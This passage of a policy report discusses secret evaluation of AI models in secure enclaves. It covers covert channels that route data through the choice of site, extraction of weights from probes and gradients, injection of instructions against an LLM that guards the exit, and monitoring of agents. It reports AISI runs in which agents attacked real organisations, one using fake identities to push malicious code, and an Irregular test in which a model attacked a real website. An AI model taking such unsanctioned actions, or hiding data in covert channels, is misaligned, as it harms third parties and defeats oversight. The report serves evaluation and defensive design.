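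The institute could instead put a second language model in the enclave to do the marking, and release only the total. It would then have to correct for the marker's mistakes. Suppose the marker flags 90% of unsafe answers and, wrongly, 5% of safe ones. If 50 of the 500 answers are unsafe, it will flag about 45 of those and 22 or 23 of the others, which makes 13.5% instead of 10%. The institute can recover the true rate if it knows both error rates:

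true rate = (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

To measure the error rates, its staff have to mark a sample of answers by hand, so some text still has to leave.

### Long tasks with tools

In an agent test, the model gets a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and may work for hours. If the institute can fit everything the model needs into the enclave, including copies of common software packages, no data has to leave until the test ends. This is realistic for many programming tasks.

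A sealed environment doesn't work for a task that needs the live web. If the model searches for a rare pathogen, the search engine receives the name even if the enclave encrypts the connection. A gateway that allows only approved sites helps, but the choice of site can still carry a message. If hidden code in the enclave makes 1,000 requests and picks one of 100 approved sites each time, it can send 1,000 × log₂(100), or about 6,600 bits, to anyone who watches the traffic. That is about 830 characters, enough for several short questions.

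These tests also produce very long records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. For a secret test, the evaluator would have to run such a tool in the enclave or on its own machines.

### Looking inside the model

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators have only *black-box access*, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't examine its internals. A good black-box test observes what a model does, so *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) is a little unfair when it says that such testing mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. But a black-box test can't reliably distinguish a model that lacks knowledge about culturing pathogens from one that is withholding it.

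Apollo Research (2026) adds that evaluators need deeper access to deal with models that recognise tests, especially when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention the test. Apollo would benefit from such access, but its argument fits the evidence that models can recognise tests without saying so.

An evaluator with deeper access could use several techniques:

- A *probe* is a small program that looks for a pattern in the model's hidden states, typically by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. It might detect that a model which gives a wrong answer has represented the right one internally.
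- *Steering* changes the hidden states while the model runs. The institute could weaken the signals linked to refusing, or to recognising a test, and see whether the answers change.
- *Input gradients* measure how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. They help an evaluator find prompts that get around the model's safety training.

The company worries that raw measurements can reveal its weights. If the institute sees 5 go into a multiplication and 15 come out, it knows that the weight is 3. The gradient of 3x is even more direct, because it is the weight itself. A real layer multiplies by matrices, but the same approach works with more examples. Llama-3-8B's hidden states are 4,096 numbers long, so an evaluator could work out one matrix from its inputs and outputs for about 4,096 varied tokens. Five answers of 1,000 tokens would provide enough data.

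*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, would put two barriers between the evaluator and the weights. Inside the enclave, a standard interface provides analytical signals but not the weights. Results then pass through a controlled exit meant to limit how much a dishonest evaluator could extract. The proposal also sets out a formal threat model, which states an attacker's assumed abilities, and three ways to deploy the system that distribute trust differently.

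A limit on extraction can be a count of bits, like the limit on how much information a score can reveal. A probe that returns yes or no for each of 500 questions releases at most 500 bits per run. Llama-3-8B's weights take up 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits, so copying them this way would take at least 256 million runs. If the evaluator could instead export the raw hidden states from all 32 layers, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce about 131 gigabytes, eight times the size of the weights.

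Counting the bits that leave the environment protects the weights much better than it protects small secrets. For example, seven bits are enough to reveal how many layers a model has, if it has no more than 128. The company would therefore also want to check what each result means, which could expose what the institute is looking for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that discussions of deeper access often overlook the evaluator's privacy, without which outsiders may find it hard to trust the evaluator's independence.

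### What has been built

According to the ICML proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but the layer for inspecting models still needs to be implemented and tested. The proposal recommends starting with a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has tried out part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The think tank attached vllm-lens, an AISI tool that copies out hidden states, and demonstrated controls on who could access the data. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software. They don't describe any attempt to smuggle weights past the controls.

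The enclave made this inspection of GLM-5.1 take 33.4% longer, compared with 6.7% for ordinary use of the model. Normally, the software records the long series of instructions for producing a token and replays it on the GPU with one command. The code that copies out hidden states can't run during a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one at a time, over an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give times for another model, which they don't name:

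| Way of running the model | No enclave | Enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Without replay | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Without replay, copying hidden states | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Giving up replay causes a larger slowdown, which the percentages don't include. It makes the model 3.6 times slower even without an enclave, and inspecting the model in an enclave takes 4.9 times as long as running it normally outside one. An institute with 500 questions could tolerate that. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off replay only for the layers under inspection, which should reduce the slowdown.

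### Models spread over many machines

GLM-5.1 only just fits on one machine with eight H200s. At two bytes per weight, it would need about 1,490 gigabytes of memory, and the machine has 1,128, so Pour Demain must have used a more compact format. The test also didn't put a company's secrets at risk, because anyone can download the model.

A larger model would need several such machines, all attested and connected by encrypted links. One compromised machine could expose the questions it processed and its share of the weights.

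There is little evidence about how much overhead this would add. Tinfoil (2026) found that earlier public measurements covered only a single GPU, except for one study of several GPUs that used emulated drivers. Tinfoil has since published its own measurements, including some on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though it has a commercial interest in the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those already in place.

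### A language model that guards the exit

An output limit of a few hundred bits works for scores, but not for a written report, where one sentence could contain a test question or a trade secret. A 2026 design called an *auditor in a box* uses a language model inside the enclave to decide what information may leave.

Both sides first sign a *plan* that lists the inputs, every prompt and program the enclave will run, and the permitted outputs. A model then checks whether each request falls within the plan. If so, the enclave runs the analysis, ordinary code scans the result for personal details, and a model compares the result with the agreed policy before releasing it. In the designers' example, a company may learn what share of a user's chats are about work, but nothing else about them. The institute could use the same method to send the company a summary of its model's failures without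 the questions.

The idea builds on *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a capable model could act as a trusted third party for tasks too vague to write as a formula. The paper acknowledges that this approach gives weaker guarantees than cryptography. Both sides have to trust the enclave, as well as the model's ability to understand the policy and apply it correctly.

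The designers of the auditor in a box identify three problems that better hardware wouldn't solve:

1. **Agreeing on the plan.** Small changes to a prompt can change what the model lets through, and neither side can try the prompt on the other's secret data. The designers expect this to take as much care as drafting a contract.
2. **Correcting mistakes.** If the model wrongly blocks something, the party affected can correct the data or propose a second question that would clear it up. The enclave checks this evidence and records the appeal in a public log, so that repeated attempts to get around the rules are visible.
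3. **Unusual or hostile input.** One side could hide instructions to the model in its data. Both sides need to inspect the model, so it has to be an open one, and an attacker can practise on a private copy. The designers suggest choosing at random from several models, or letting each side add a secret filter.

The designers expect the appeals process to settle almost any dispute, which seems optimistic. Appeals help a party whose harmless result was blocked. But if the model lets a test question through, the institute may never find out and so never appeal. A fixed limit on output length is a better safeguard because it still holds when someone fools the model.

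The prototype runs the whole procedure in a real enclave, but its public demonstration lets anyone sign in as both parties. No one with a reason to break the prototype has tested it yet.

### Who watches the agent?

A company that can't read a test also can't see what its model does during the test. This matters because a model can do harm while being tested. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran one hacking test 122 times on seven models. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents took actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the code's reviewer rejected it.

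AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that block hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents to stay off the open internet, and that its monitoring wasn't designed for watching the runs live. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

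AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs the tests. AISI could then resume most of its evaluations.

Attestation can't replace this kind of monitoring. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the test would stop at once. But the usual measurements record software as it loads, so they wouldn't show a later change unless measurement continued during the test. An agent can also send a malicious file over a permitted connection without changing any software.

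The evaluator is the obvious party to watch a secret test. It wrote the task, so it knows which actions are out of bounds, and it can read the whole transcript without exposing anything new. In July, AISI's own staff noticed the problem. A monitoring program in the enclave could check each action before it took effect, and the evaluator's staff could follow the run over an attested channel. They would need the power to stop the test even if the company had rented the machine.

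The company still has good reason to want a warning if its model attacks somebody. The enclave could send the company an alarm that names one of eight kinds of incident and ends the run. Even if the company notes the minute the alarm goes off in a 24-hour test, it learns at most 14 bits from the alarm.

Relying on the evaluator alone would be risky, though. A small evaluator may not have the staff to watch a test overnight, and even AISI had to rebuild its controls, despite support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An outside security team that both sides approve could help if the institute were willing to show it the test.

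On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that would be difficult to follow in an enclave. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway and having a plan to shut agents down if the monitoring fails. They also recommend preserving the model's weights and the test environment for investigators, but an enclave normally makes its memory unreadable at shutdown by destroying the key.

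The two sides could compromise by having the enclave save an encrypted log before it shuts down. They could split the key so that neither side could open the log alone, and publish a hash of the log to reveal later changes. But a copy of the questions would then survive the test, and someone who stole both shares of the key could read it.

### Disputed results

Evaluators also make mistakes. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that the security company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. A target's made-up name matched a real website, which the model attacked. The commentary argues that every evaluation should leave a receipt, so that an evaluator who discovers a faulty setting months later can tell clients whether it affected their tests.

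The company has a strong case for being allowed to examine a result that might delay a product worth billions. The institute may have used the wrong settings, or its answer key may be wrong, as Epoch AI's was for some FrontierMath problems. If only the institute can see the evidence, the company cannot show that the result is mistaken.

But a company that could read the questions whenever it disputed a score would have a reason to dispute every bad one, and the institute couldn't safely reuse questions the company's staff had read. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to document their methods and the configuration they tested, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test.

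The two sides can settle many disputes without revealing the test questions. If the company suspects that the institute cut its model's answers short, the enclave can report how many answers reached the length limit. If a setting was wrong, the institute can correct it and run the same questions again. A signed receipt that lists the settings would help in both cases.

A dispute about the answer key is harder to settle, because somebody has to read the questions. The company could nominate a *clean team*, which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as staff who can see confidential information but are kept away from competitive decisions. For classified questions, an outside expert with the right clearance would be safer. The expert could check a random sample, as in an audit before the test, and report the number of errors without revealing the questions to the company.
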